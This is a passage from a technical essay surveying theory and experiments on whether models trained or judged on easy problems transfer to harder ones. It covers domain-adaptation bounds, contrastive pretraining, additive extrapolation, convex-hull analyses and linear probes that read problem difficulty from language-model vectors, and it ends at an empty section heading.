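Under the largest change, reweighting hardly improved on the original network, while the three methods that require something closer to coverage lost much less accuracy. This supports the case for coverage, at least for changes in label shares. None of these tests involves harder problems.

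### Rebuilding the input

Since η is 0 for one-to-one maps, Johansson and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when a decoder can't rebuild the input from the representation. They conjecture that, for sufficiently smooth problems, η is smaller when φ is closer to being invertible. As an example, they cite *Domain Separation Networks* (2016), which trains one encoder shared by both sets and a private encoder for each. One penalty makes the shared representations of the two sets similar, and another makes the shared and private parts encode different things.

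But the survey *Deep Visual Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes the decoder as rebuilding each input from the shared and private parts together, so the shared part needn't be close to invertible. For two-digit numbers, the shared part could be the last digit and the private part the tens digit. The decoder would rebuild 57 perfectly from 7 and 5, but a head that reads only the shared part would still make the 42 errors.

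Reconstructing the input perfectly from the shared part alone would rule this out, but it would also make φ one-to-one, which adds no coverage. Imperfect reconstruction can let φ merge inputs, but the penalty doesn't depend on which details matter for the answer. A single wrong digit can make a long solution incorrect, yet failing to reconstruct that digit may add almost nothing to the error. A reconstruction penalty therefore gives little protection when hard solutions fail in this way.

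### Bounds that include both kinds of shift

Some earlier bounds replace λ with a term for the difference between the easy and hard label rules at the same point. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this term has no definite value when the supports differ. Where there are no easy problems, any easy label rule is equally valid, so its difference from the hard rule could be anything.

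They instead compare labels at pairs of points. Optimal transport pairs easy problems with hard ones so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible, and a small extra term makes the best pairing unique. Let W be the resulting transport cost, and let C be the average difference between the label rules at the two points of a pair. With absolute error as the loss, the bound is

err_T ≤ err_S + L·W + C,

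where L is the fastest rate at which the head's output can change with z. Every term has a definite value even when the supports are disjoint, and the part that depends on distance doesn't change if someone rescales z, because L changes in the opposite direction.

The bound can have a definite value and still be useless. In the interval example, easy problems lie between −1 and 0 and hard ones between 1 and 2. Every pairing has an average distance of 2, so the extra term selects random pairs, whose labels differ half the time. A head that goes from 0 to 1 within the easy interval has L of at least 1, so the bound is above 2.5, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. Swapping the hard labels doesn't change the bound, so it can't be used to predict which head will work.

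Estimating C requires labels for both sets, so the bound in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) is a way to explain failures after the fact. Chen and Xia trained a model on 60 families of enzymes, tested it on 120 others, and traced most of its failure to differences in the label rule. On two image benchmarks, they measured the shift in the network's last representation. The bound followed the test error well on one benchmark but was much looser on the other, which was more complex. Researchers could do the same analysis on hard problems that have reliable answers, to see whether distance or a changed label rule increases error more.

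*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) bounds the hard error by adding two terms to the easy error, one for the change in label shares and one for the change within each label. For the judge that accepts 98% of correct and 5% of incorrect solutions, the easy error is 2.3%, and the change in shares adds 0.6 × 2% + 0.6 × 5% = 4.2%. The last term is a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between easy and hard solutions with the same label. If that distance is 0, the bound is 6.5%, while the true hard error is 4.1%. This bound also stays finite for disjoint supports, but measuring its last term also requires labels for hard solutions. To make the bound trainable, the paper replaces the distance with a training loss plus two further terms, one of which is the diameter of the representation space. The Wasserstein distance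 can never exceed that diameter, so the resulting bound is no tighter than one that uses the diameter alone.

Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, which *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) restates, needs no labels for the hard problems. It uses a critic, a second predictor trained to agree with the model on easy problems and disagree with it as much as possible on hard ones. The model's error on hard problems is at most its error on easy problems, plus the critic's disagreement rate on hard problems minus its rate on easy ones, plus an allowance for sampling. This assumes that the true labels don't produce a larger gap between the two rates than the critic does. In the divisibility example, if the only possible critics are the last-digit rule and the remainder rule, each rule's critic is the other one, and the bound is 46.7% for both. That equals the last-digit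 rule's error on hard problems but is far above the remainder rule's. With unrestricted critics the assumption is safe, but a critic can then disagree with the model on every hard number, which makes the bound 100%.

### Label rules that change gradually

The transport bound increases as hard problems get farther from easy ones, whereas the coverage bound depends only on how much of the hard distribution falls outside the easy support, not on how far outside it falls. Some evidence suggests that distance matters when the shift is in difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that training on problems of one difficulty helped most on test problems of similar difficulty, and helped less as the gap grew in either direction. They measured accuracy, not representations, so the result doesn't show whether the harder problems lay outside the region that training covered or followed a different label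 rule within it.

If the label rule changes gradually with difficulty, labelled data from several levels might reveal the trend. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a separate classifier for each labelled set and use unlabelled target inputs to find the sets most like the target. They average those sets' classifiers, giving more weight to the closest. Their proof assumes that sets with similar inputs have similar label rules. One part of the error bound shrinks as (K/E)^(1/d), where K is the number of sets averaged, E is the number available and d is the number of ways in which sets can vary. If the sets are twelve school grades and K = 1, this factor is 0.08 when grades differ in one way and 0.44 when they differ in three.

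The proof also assumes that the target set comes from the same population as the labelled sets. Seventh-grade problems could meet that condition if the labelled grades include the sixth and the eighth. Research problems lie beyond every labelled grade, so the nearest classifier may still be far away.

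## Transfer to hard problems without overlap

The coverage bound counts every hard problem outside the easy support as an error, but a head can do much better. Suppose a judge represents each proposed solution by two numbers, z = (d, c). The first, d, tracks the problem's difficulty and lies between 0 and 1 for easy problems and between 3 and 4 for hard ones. The second, c, is 0.2 if the solution is correct and −0.2 if it is not.

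Every hard z is at least 2 away from every easy z, so the supports are disjoint. A head that outputs "correct" whenever c is positive still makes no errors on either set, so transfer does not require overlap in the representation.

The easy labels don't single out this head, though. Another head answers "correct" whenever

c + 0.1(d − 0.5)

is positive. On easy problems the second term lies between −0.05 and 0.05, too little to change the sign, so this head also fits every easy label. On hard problems the term lies between 0.25 and 0.35, which outweighs c = −0.2. The head then accepts every incorrect hard solution, for an error of 50% if half of them are incorrect.

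If a replaces 0.1, the head fits the easy labels for any a between −0.4 and 0.4, but it gets all the hard problems right only if a is between about −0.057 and 0.057, a seventh of that range. The training method determines which value the head learns. A max-margin classifier, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, would have a = 0. But if the correct easy solutions all had d between 0.6 and 1, and the incorrect ones all had d between 0 and 0.4, it would have a = 0.5 and accept every hard solution.

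### Overlap in the part that the head reads

The good head uses only c, which takes the same two values in both sets and has the same relation to the label in each. So c meets both conditions for transfer, coverage and a shared label rule, although z as a whole fails coverage. A domain classifier can always distinguish the sets using d, but its success doesn't show whether the head uses d.

The HΔH divergence accounts for this because it depends on the class of heads. For the class of heads that read only c, both the divergence and λ are 0, and the bound guarantees that the good head makes no errors on hard problems. For the class of all linear heads, the divergence is 2, its maximum, because the heads "d is above 2" and "always no" agree on every easy problem and disagree on every hard one.

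Overlap of this kind is easy to find after the fact, because a head's answers are computed from z and, for most heads, both answers occur in both sets. For example, a head might follow the sign of c when d is below 2 and reverse it when d is above 2. If half the solutions in each set are correct, the head's answers have the same distribution in both sets. It still gets every hard problem wrong, because the relationship between its answers and the labels is reversed on that set.

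A head's scores on unlabelled hard problems can still reveal some failures. With a = 0.1, easy scores have magnitudes between 0.15 and 0.25, while hard scores are between 0.05 and 0.15 for incorrect solutions and between 0.45 and 0.55 for correct ones. Someone could notice without hard labels that the hard scores fall outside the easy range, but this check would not detect the reversing head.

### Contrastive pretraining

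Image networks can learn features arranged somewhat like c and d. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) studied contrastive pretraining, in which a network first learns from unlabelled source and target images. The training alters images at random, for instance by cropping them or changing their colours, and teaches the network to give versions of the same image similar features and versions of different images dissimilar ones. The team then fine-tuned the network on labelled source images. No part of the procedure pushes the source and target features together.

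The table compares its accuracy on the target with that of two methods that used the same alterations. DomainNet has 40 object classes in four styles, including photographs and sketches. The other datasets are also standard image benchmarks.

| Target accuracy (%) | Source labels only | Domain-adversarial | Contrastive pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of 12 pairs | 37.7 | 45.8 | 44.9 |
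| Living-17 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Entity-30 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 62.0 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |

Contrastive pretraining did about as well as the adversarial network on DomainNet and better on the other datasets, but its features kept the sets further apart. On DomainNet, a classifier telling two styles of the same class apart was wrong 7.5% of the time with the contrastive features and 13.6% with the adversarial ones. An error of 7.5% corresponds to a divergence of about 1.7 out of 2, at which the bound guarantees almost nothing.

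Shen and colleagues explain the transfer with four pictures: a sketch of a clock, a sketch of a butterfly, and a photograph of each. Only the sketches have labels. The connection between two pictures is the probability that random alterations of a single original produce both of them. Let w₀ be the connection within one class and style, w_style the connection when only the style differs, w_class when only the class differs, and w_both when both differ. The condition for transfer is

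w₀ > max(w_style, w_class) and min(w_style, w_class) > w_both.

So an altered photograph of a clock should be less likely to resemble a sketch of a butterfly than a sketch of a clock or a photograph of a butterfly.

In the version of contrastive learning they analyse, the learned features are the strongest patterns (the leading eigenvectors) in the table of connections. Four pictures give four patterns. The last two columns show the strength of each pattern, first for relative weights w₀ = 10, w_style = 3, w_class = 4 and w_both = 1, and then with w_style and w_both swapped.

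| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Condition holds | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Style | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| Class | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 4 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The class and mixed patterns are identical on the sketches and opposite on the photographs, so a learner cannot tell which one to use from any number of labelled sketches. A network with room for three features drops the weakest pattern. If the condition holds, the mixed pattern is the weakest, and a max-margin head fitted to the sketches classifies both photographs correctly. If the weights are swapped, the network drops the class pattern instead, and the head gets both photographs wrong. The network keeps the style pattern in both cases, so the sketches and photographs remain perfectly separable from each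 other.

Pretraining can therefore resolve what the source labels leave undetermined, but only because someone chose alterations that seldom change class and style together. The result also depends on the head. The max-margin head gives the style feature no weight, but because this feature has the same value on both sketches, another head could give it any weight and cancel the effect there with the constant feature.

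Shen and colleagues prove a version for r classes, with connections drawn at random according to the four probabilities. The target error of a network with r + 1 features, a linear head and a penalty on large weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples per class and style. The error of the best linear classifier for style shrinks at the same rate, so more data both improves transfer and makes the sets easier to tell apart.

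They then estimated the connections in real images by how often a classifier confuses altered images from two groups. On DomainNet the confusion rate was 27.4% when only the style differed, 32.9% when only the class differed and 25.1% when both did, so the condition holds narrowly. A formula based on the ratios of these rates explained 78% of the variance in how well the 12 pairs transferred, but its two exponents were fitted to only those 12 points.

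A second experiment, on Living-17, is more convincing because the team changed the connections between the two sets. They pretrained only on the images that a domain classifier classified most confidently, which are the least likely to link the sets. Target accuracy was 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size.

As in the two-number example, the direction in feature space that separates the domains was almost at right angles to the directions that separate the classes, with an average cosine below 0.02. But class directions fitted separately to the source and the target had a cosine of only 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, so the source and target only partly shared a rule.

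### Weaker conditions and failures

*Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) points out that this proof needs a strong symmetry that real data probably lack. Its own proof drops the requirement on w_class. In its simplest form, the new proof assumes that every target input is several times more connected to its own class in the source than to any other class there (a factor of eight is enough). The source and target need not overlap. With the same features, a dog-or-cat classifier can then transfer from photographs to sketches, and a photograph-or-sketch classifier can transfer from dogs to cats.

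It is less clear what would connect easy and hard written solutions. Correct hard solutions would need to be more strongly connected to correct easy solutions than incorrect hard solutions are. Random edits would not achieve this, because changing a single character can make a correct solution incorrect. The edits would have to preserve correctness, and designing them requires some knowledge of what makes a hard solution correct.

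Contrastive pretraining has also failed to improve performance outside the training distribution on some scientific data, as *Towards Precision Photometric Type Ia Supernova Cosmology with Machine Learning* (2024) reports. The proposed explanation is that generic augmentations connect the source and target domains poorly for some tasks, for example when the domains are so far apart that examples of the same class are barely connected. Hard problems could easily be this far from easy ones.

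However, a model may not need to see the target set during pretraining. *Feature contamination* (2024) describes a test with CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-caption model. A linear rule applied to CLIP's features separated sketches from the training domains almost perfectly, whereas an ordinary network trained on the labelled images mixed them together. CLIP seems to have separated class from domain in much the same way, even though its pretraining did not explicitly target the sketches.

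More recent work has gone in two directions. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) builds on connections between examples of the same class in different domains, for tasks where the learner has several labelled domains and no target data. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* puts the adversarial penalty back into contrastive pretraining. With networks trained from scratch on six pairs of domains of office photographs, it beat the plain adversarial network on four pairs, but its average was lower (24.7% against 29.1%). On a second benchmark, the same version did worse than training on source labels alone for all six pairs. The experiments don't separate the effects of the adversarial penalty and contrastive pretraining. The proof assumes that the distributions of z match, so it cannot explain transfer without overlap.

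### Additivity and other structure

The argument for transfer through contrastive pretraining relies on a linear head with small weights and on connections between the easy and hard problems. Other arguments assume that the label rule has a particular form, instead of assuming that the easy problems cover the hard ones.

The simplest such assumption is linearity. If the easy labels gave the value of c instead of its sign, and the label were a linear function of z, linear regression would find that function exactly, and it would hold at any d. This requires the easy examples to vary in every direction that affects the label. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) gives an example with three factors in which the training conditions vary only the first two, so the data determine the effects of those two but not of the third. A hard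 problem that needs a skill absent from every easy problem would be a similar case.

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, allow curved functions. They note that even a two-layer neural network has no guarantee outside the training support without further assumptions. Theirs is additivity,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where each fᵢ can be any function of its own feature or group of features. They prove that such models extrapolate to new combinations if each feature has roughly the same distribution in both sets and the features are not too strongly correlated in training.

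For example, suppose two features are each 0 or 1, and the training data give f(0,0) = 2, f(0,1) = 6 and f(1,0) = 4. Additivity implies that f(1,1) = 6 + 4 − 2 = 8, although (1,1) never occurred in training. If training contained only (0,0) and (1,1), both values of each feature would occur, but it would be impossible to tell how much each feature contributed to the change in f. The condition on correlations rules out this case.

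In *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang assume a product instead of a sum: the label is an inner product of two vectors, one computed from each feature. In the simplest case each vector is a single number, and the same three training values give f(1,1) = 6 × 4 / 2 = 12, rather than the 8 given by the sum. The product form also needs the combinations seen in training to be rich enough, and it fails here if f(0,0) is 0.

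Two papers allow further kinds of interaction. In *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), training data that contain every attribute and every pair of attributes are enough for larger combinations, provided that no three attributes interact in a way that the pairs don't account for. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, predict the effects of drug combinations from data on one drug at a time. Their model adds random noise to the combined dose before a curved function converts it into a response, so the spread of responses at one dose shows how the function behaves at nearby doses. They prove that, if the response always moves in the same direction as the noise, single-drug data determine the response to every combination of doses within the tested ranges. This result relies on noise that is absent from problems like sums, where the question fixes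 the answer.

All these results on combinations assume that the training data cover each feature's own values. They would help if hard problems were new combinations of familiar values, but d never exceeds 1 in training. In an additive score f₁(d) + f₂(c), the easy data don't constrain f₁ between 3 and 4. Knowing that f₁ only rises doesn't help much, since *Engression* (2023) notes that two increasing functions can agree throughout the training range and differ by any amount outside it. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation is possible for certain holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that their behaviour in one region constrains them elsewhere. A head that jumps from "incorrect" to "correct" is not such a function, though the score behind it might be.

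### Separate factors

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits the two-number example more closely. It assumes that two hidden factors produce each input. One determines the label and stays within its training range, like c, while the other leaves its range but doesn't affect the label, like d. A learner that can recover the first factor can apply the rule from the training data directly. According to the paper, extrapolation is impossible if the factor that leaves its range also affects the label.

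Their first theorem covers changes that can affect every part of the input, as a new camera angle affects every pixel. It requires the second factor to stay within a distance of

D / 2J

from its training range, where D is the gap between the classes at the edge of that range and J limits how fast the input changes with the factors. If the input is simply the pair (d, c), then D = 0.4 and J = 1, so the limit is 0.2. The nearest hard problems are ten times as far away.

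The second theorem has no distance limit. It covers changes that leave part of the input untouched, if that part is enough to identify the class. For example, a cow is still recognisable with the moon as its background. The pair (d, c) qualifies because d and c are separate numbers. But a harder problem usually differs from an easy one throughout its text, which is more like changing the camera angle than changing the background.

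In simulations with two classes, their method classified 69% to 78% of targets correctly at various distances, compared with 45% to 59% for a model trained only on the source. Each setting had 50 runs with one target each. The theorems guarantee perfect recovery of the label factor under ideal conditions, so the practical method falls well short of what they show is possible.

### Whether anyone can test the assumptions

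Without hard labels, nobody can confirm that any of these assumptions holds on hard problems. Shen and colleagues needed target labels to estimate the connections between classes. Šola and colleagues write that it is hard to tell from the single-drug data whether a wrong number of interaction terms would matter, and they recommend checking on a test set. If the meaning of c changed above d = 2, the easy data would look the same. One could therefore object that assuming structure is no better than assuming outright that the label rule carries over.

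The best reply is that structure lets a few hard labels determine many others. Suppose a linear head can classify all the problems in the two-number example, and people manage to label two hard solutions at d = 4, one correct and one incorrect. Any linear head that gets those two and all the easy problems right must also be right at every d in between, because its boundary is a straight line and cannot leave the gap between the classes and come back. The two labels therefore determine the whole hard set, whereas without the assumption of linearity they would determine only those two points.

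Knowledge from outside the training data can also support an assumption. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) compares flexible machine learning models with models constrained by theory. The flexible models did well within the range of their training data and failed outside it, while the constrained models were biased within the range but generally transferred better. Some of the flexible models were built from decision trees, which treat any input beyond the training range as if it were at the edge of that range. This behavior would correct the bad head in the two-number example, because c + 0.1(d − 0.5) has the right sign for every hard problem when d is held at 1, but it contributed to the failure of the shipping models. The right way to extend a rule depends on the subject, and there is no comparable theory of what makes a research-level solution correct.

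When people cannot label any hard problems, they can still test on the most difficult problems they can label. In the example, correct answers up to d = 1 limit a to 0.4 in either direction, and correct answers up to d = 2 would limit it to 0.133. Getting every hard problem right up to d = 4 requires a limit of 0.057.

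## Where language models place hard problems

Whether easy problems cover hard ones depends on where a trained network places the two sets relative to each other. Researchers can measure this without knowing the answer to any hard problem, because they only have to run the network on both sets and compare the resulting vectors. But different methods of comparison can give opposite results on the same vectors, and none shows whether the rule for labeling easy problems also holds for hard ones.

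### Three measures of overlap

One measure of overlap is how accurately a trained classifier tells easy vectors from hard ones. This accuracy also gives the estimate of the divergence. As before, high accuracy may come from a difference that the head ignores. Researchers also have to test the classifier on new problems, because it may separate the training vectors even if the labels are assigned at random. A language model's vectors often have thousands of coordinates, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 500 randomly labeled vectors from 500 others when they have 999 or more.

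Another measure is the distance from each hard vector to the nearest easy ones, compared with the usual distances between easy vectors. Like coverage, it only checks from hard to easy, so easy problems that are far from every hard one don't count against overlap. But it weights every coordinate equally, whether or not the head uses it. A correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit may be each other's nearest neighbours.

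A third measure uses the convex hull of the easy vectors, the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The hull of three points is a triangle. A hard vector is outside the hull exactly when some flat boundary separates it from all the easy vectors. A linear head's score for a weighted average of vectors is the same weighted average of their scores. So if a hard vector is in the hull of the easy vectors labelled "correct", every linear head that fits the easy labels must also label it "correct", though that label may be wrong. A vector in the hull can still be far from every easy vector. If the easy vectors are spread around a circle, its centre is inside the hull but a full radius away from each of them.

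### Test images and the convex hull

Most of the evidence about hulls comes from image classifiers. Researchers have disagreed about whether new images that fall outside the training images' hull in pixel space fall inside the training images' hull in a network's feature space.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that test images do not fall inside the convex hull of the training images. They took a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and computed its 512 features for the training and test images of three datasets. They picked some of the features at random and counted the test images that fell inside the training images' hull in those features.

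| Test images inside the hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A point inside the hull for all 512 features is also inside the hull for any subset of them, so the share for the full vectors can't be higher than these shares. The cause is the number of dimensions. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to be inside the examples' hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is 11 trillion for d = 100.

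*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) found the same for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Every test image was outside the training set's convex hull, both in pixel space and in the network's last hidden layer, which has only 64 features. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) tested whether this affects the network's answers by moving each test image to the nearest point of the hull and classifying it again.

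| | Pixels | Last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Test images inside the hull | none | none |
| Accuracy on the original test images | above 90% | above 90% |
| Accuracy after moving them to the hull | 33% | unchanged |
| Training images behind the nearest hull point that share the test image's label | 27% | 78% |

In the last hidden layer, 78.3% of the test images were also closer to the hull than to the nearest boundary between classes. So the network had moved the images close enough to the hull that the remaining gap did not affect its answers, though they were still outside it.

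Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that the hull depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a network turns a single quantity s into two features, s and s². With training examples at s = 0 and s = 1, the hull in feature space is the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). An example at s = 0.5 has the features (0.5, 0.25), which is off that line, although 0.5 is between 0 and 1. Balestriero and colleagues had considered such curves and concluded that having only one dimension along the curve doesn't make new examples more likely to fall inside the hull, because the hull has to fill all the dimensions that the curve bends through. Bonnasse-Gahot proposes measuring position along the curve instead.

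Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, on the 128 features in the last hidden layer of several classifiers. Four to eight numbers were enough to rebuild the features without reducing accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and better classifiers needed fewer. In the space of those numbers, nearly all the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, only about half were, which allowed a comparison of images inside and outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image was a much better predictor than hull membership of whether an image was classified correctly, and the effect of membership varied across networks and datasets.

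In all of these experiments, the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, so the training distribution covers them by definition. A measure that puts them all outside the training data therefore misses this coverage. Similarly, finding hard problems outside the hull of the easy ones in a model's full vectors would tell us little, since new easy problems would probably be outside it too.

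The compressed hull could lead to the opposite mistake. An autoencoder trained on easy vectors discards whatever doesn't vary among them, so it might place a hard vector inside the hull by dropping the features that make it unusual. One could check for this without labels by testing whether the model's answers to hard problems change when it uses the rebuilt vectors.

### Reading difficulty from a model's vectors

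For language models, researchers have mostly asked whether the vectors show how hard a problem is, which is closer to the first measure. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested 60 models with linear probes, which predict a difficulty rating as a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates while the model stays frozen. They took 500 problems from each of three sets and recorded the models' vectors at the end of the prompt, before any answer. They trained the probes on four fifths of the problems and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty on the rest. The table gives the highest and lowest results among the models, using the best layer and position for each.

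| Problems | Source of the ratings | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (school mathematics competitions) | human results | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | human results | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | language models' results | 0.58 | 0.37 |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models. That may be true, but the datasets also contain different problems. GSM8K has only grade-school questions, and a narrower range of difficulty usually lowers a correlation.

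Even models with half a billion parameters reached at least 0.82 on AMC, though models that small are unlikely to solve many competition problems. A model can apparently represent how hard a problem looks without being able to solve it. Some of this signal comes from wording: *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) found that surface features of the text explained about half of the variation in a similar probe's predictions. But a predictor based on word frequencies was much worse than the probe on new problems, so the vectors contain more than word frequencies. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) shows two ways to control for such effects. It removes the effect of solution length from both the vectors and the ratings, and it compares the probe with one that uses only simple counts, such as the number of words and numerals in the prompt.

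The signal also extends to problems unlike those used to fit the probe. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on rated problems from DeepMath, most of them much harder than school arithmetic. When they applied it to the school arithmetic questions in GSM8K, it correctly placed them at the easy end. They also note that plots of the vectors in a few dimensions don't clearly show the difference, although the probe finds it in the full space. Two sets that look mixed in a plot may therefore be easy to tell apart.

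Balestriero and colleagues give a similar warning about plots. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of all the others, and plotted them in two dimensions with eight popular methods. In the plots, corners appeared to lie among the others.

How well a difficulty probe transfers to other languages can depend on the layer it is trained on. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, translated the AMC problems into 21 languages. Probes on late layers were more accurate in the language they were trained on but did poorly in others, while probes on early layers were less accurate in that language but transferred much better. So two sets of problems can share a region, or a rule for predicting difficulty, in one layer but not in another.

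Training a model to give better answers need not remove the difficulty signal. Lugoloobi and Russell tracked a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning on mathematics, which raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 64.7% to 76.2%. The difficulty ratings of AMC competition problems remained as readable from the model's vectors as before or became more so, which suggests that its vectors for easy and hard competition problems did not become more alike. The GSM8K ratings, however, became less readable in many layers.

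### Moving problems along the difficulty direction

A probe's weights define a direction in the representation space, from easy problems to hard ones. If a model fails on hard problems because their vectors lie too far along this direction, moving those vectors back towards the easy ones should help the model solve them.

Lugoloobi and Russell tried this by adding multiples of the direction, from −3 to +3, to the vectors of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as it answered MATH-500 problems. Accuracy improved when they moved the vectors towards "easy", most of all at −3, and mostly fell when they moved them towards "hard". In one case, the unmodified model repeated a fragment of a word until it reached the length limit, while the modified model wrote some code and gave the right answer.

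More overlap may not be what raised accuracy, because accuracy rose for easy problems as well as hard ones, and easy problems had no gap to close. The change also made the answers shorter and made the model write more Python, so a simpler explanation is that it stopped runaway repetition and switched the model to a better method.

Other experiments have had less clear effects. In a preregistered test, *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* moved a Qwen model's vectors two standard deviations along a difficulty direction. This changed the probe's predictions from later layers but not the length of the model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues strengthened or weakened individual attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Changing four "easy" and four "hard" heads in Qwen2.5-7B shifted the probe's ratings as they expected. But with a separately trained probe, changing random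 heads shifted that model's ratings towards "easy" more than changing the chosen heads did (by 0.37 against 0.14). A direction can therefore predict difficulty well without playing much part in how the model solves the problem.

### Harder problems and sparser vectors

A probe can find a difference but doesn't explain what form it takes. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, report a specific one, which is that harder problems have sparser vectors, with more of the activity in a few coordinates. Their main measure is top-k energy, the share of a vector's squared length that comes from its largest k% of coordinates:

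E_k(h) = Σ h_i² over the largest k% ÷ Σ h_i² over all coordinates.

For a vector with ten coordinates, one equal to 3 and nine equal to 1, the top-10% energy is 9/18 = 0.5. If all ten were equal, it would be 0.1. Multiplying the whole vector by a constant doesn't change its top-10% energy.

Researchers examined the last layer's vector at the end of the prompt and made problems harder in four ways: using more advanced mathematics, increasing the number of multiple-choice options from 10 to 15 or 20 by adding wrong answers, adding a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training, and lengthening the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Top-k energy, which is higher when a vector is concentrated in fewer entries, rose in all four cases. Across the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, the absolute correlation between level and sparsity was above 0.89 on every measure they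 used.

That correlation is between averages, and the correlation for individual problems could be much weaker. Suppose the correlation between level and sparsity is 0.2 for individual problems, so level explains 4% of the variance in sparsity and the other 96% is noise. Averaging over 100 problems at each level divides the variance of the noise by 100, to 0.96% of the original variance. Level then explains 4/4.96, or 81%, of the remaining variance, and the correlation between the averages is about 0.9.

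Measurements on single problems correlate only weakly with difficulty. On 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, rated for difficulty from about 1 to 10, the p-values for a 7-billion-parameter model were below 10⁻¹¹⁷, but with so many problems a correlation of about 0.23 is enough for that. For two smaller models, the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.27 and 0.13. If both quantities followed bell curves, someone using top-10% energy to guess whether a problem was in the harder half would be right about 59% of the time at a correlation of 0.27. Easy and hard problems therefore overlap almost completely on this measure.

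The pattern also appears mostly in the network's last layers. At layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was −0.09, so harder problems had slightly less sparse vectors there. With longer background texts, the middle layers hardly changed, but the last few diverged sharply.

It isn't certain that difficulty drives the effect. Three of the four methods make the prompt longer or stranger as well as harder. Jin and colleagues also put different texts before simple questions, such as the colour of a mango's flesh. The top-5% energy was 0.57 after a related sentence about bananas, 0.60 after a false one, and 0.76 after a single random word. A random word should not make the question harder than a false statement does, so sparsity may be more closely related to how unusual the prompt is than to how hard the problem is.

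### How training might produce the pattern

Jin and colleagues attribute sparsity to unfamiliar inputs. In their account, a model first learns a task with a few strong features and then spreads the information over many. This spreading doesn't extend to inputs unlike the training data, so their vectors stay concentrated in a few features.

To test this, they trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, in which some facts follow from others by rules. In the largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, the average top-5% energy rose from 0.275 to about 0.318 in the first 1,300 steps, then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000 while accuracy stayed high. At step 2,500, the average energy was 0.296 for facts from the training set, 0.298 for new facts of medium difficulty and 0.301 for the hardest facts, which the model got right only 38% of the time. The order is as predicted,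 but the differences are tiny, and the smaller models showed no clear trend. The hardest facts needed fewer reasoning steps than the medium ones, and were hard because the short rules often allowed several valid answers.

The two-stage pattern is better supported than the explanation for it, because the proof that accompanies the experiment fits that explanation only loosely. In the proof, the early concentration comes from weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks a model's weights, and the later spreading comes from training examples that the model still gets wrong. But the experiment used no weight decay, and the proof doesn't compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones.

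If the account is right, sparsity would be a sign that an input is unfamiliar, meaning that training included few similar examples. But "training" here covers everything the model has learned from, including the vast amount of text used in pretraining. The labeled easy problems are a small part of that, so a problem could be familiar from pretraining but unlike any of the labeled easy problems.

### What readable difficulty implies for coverage

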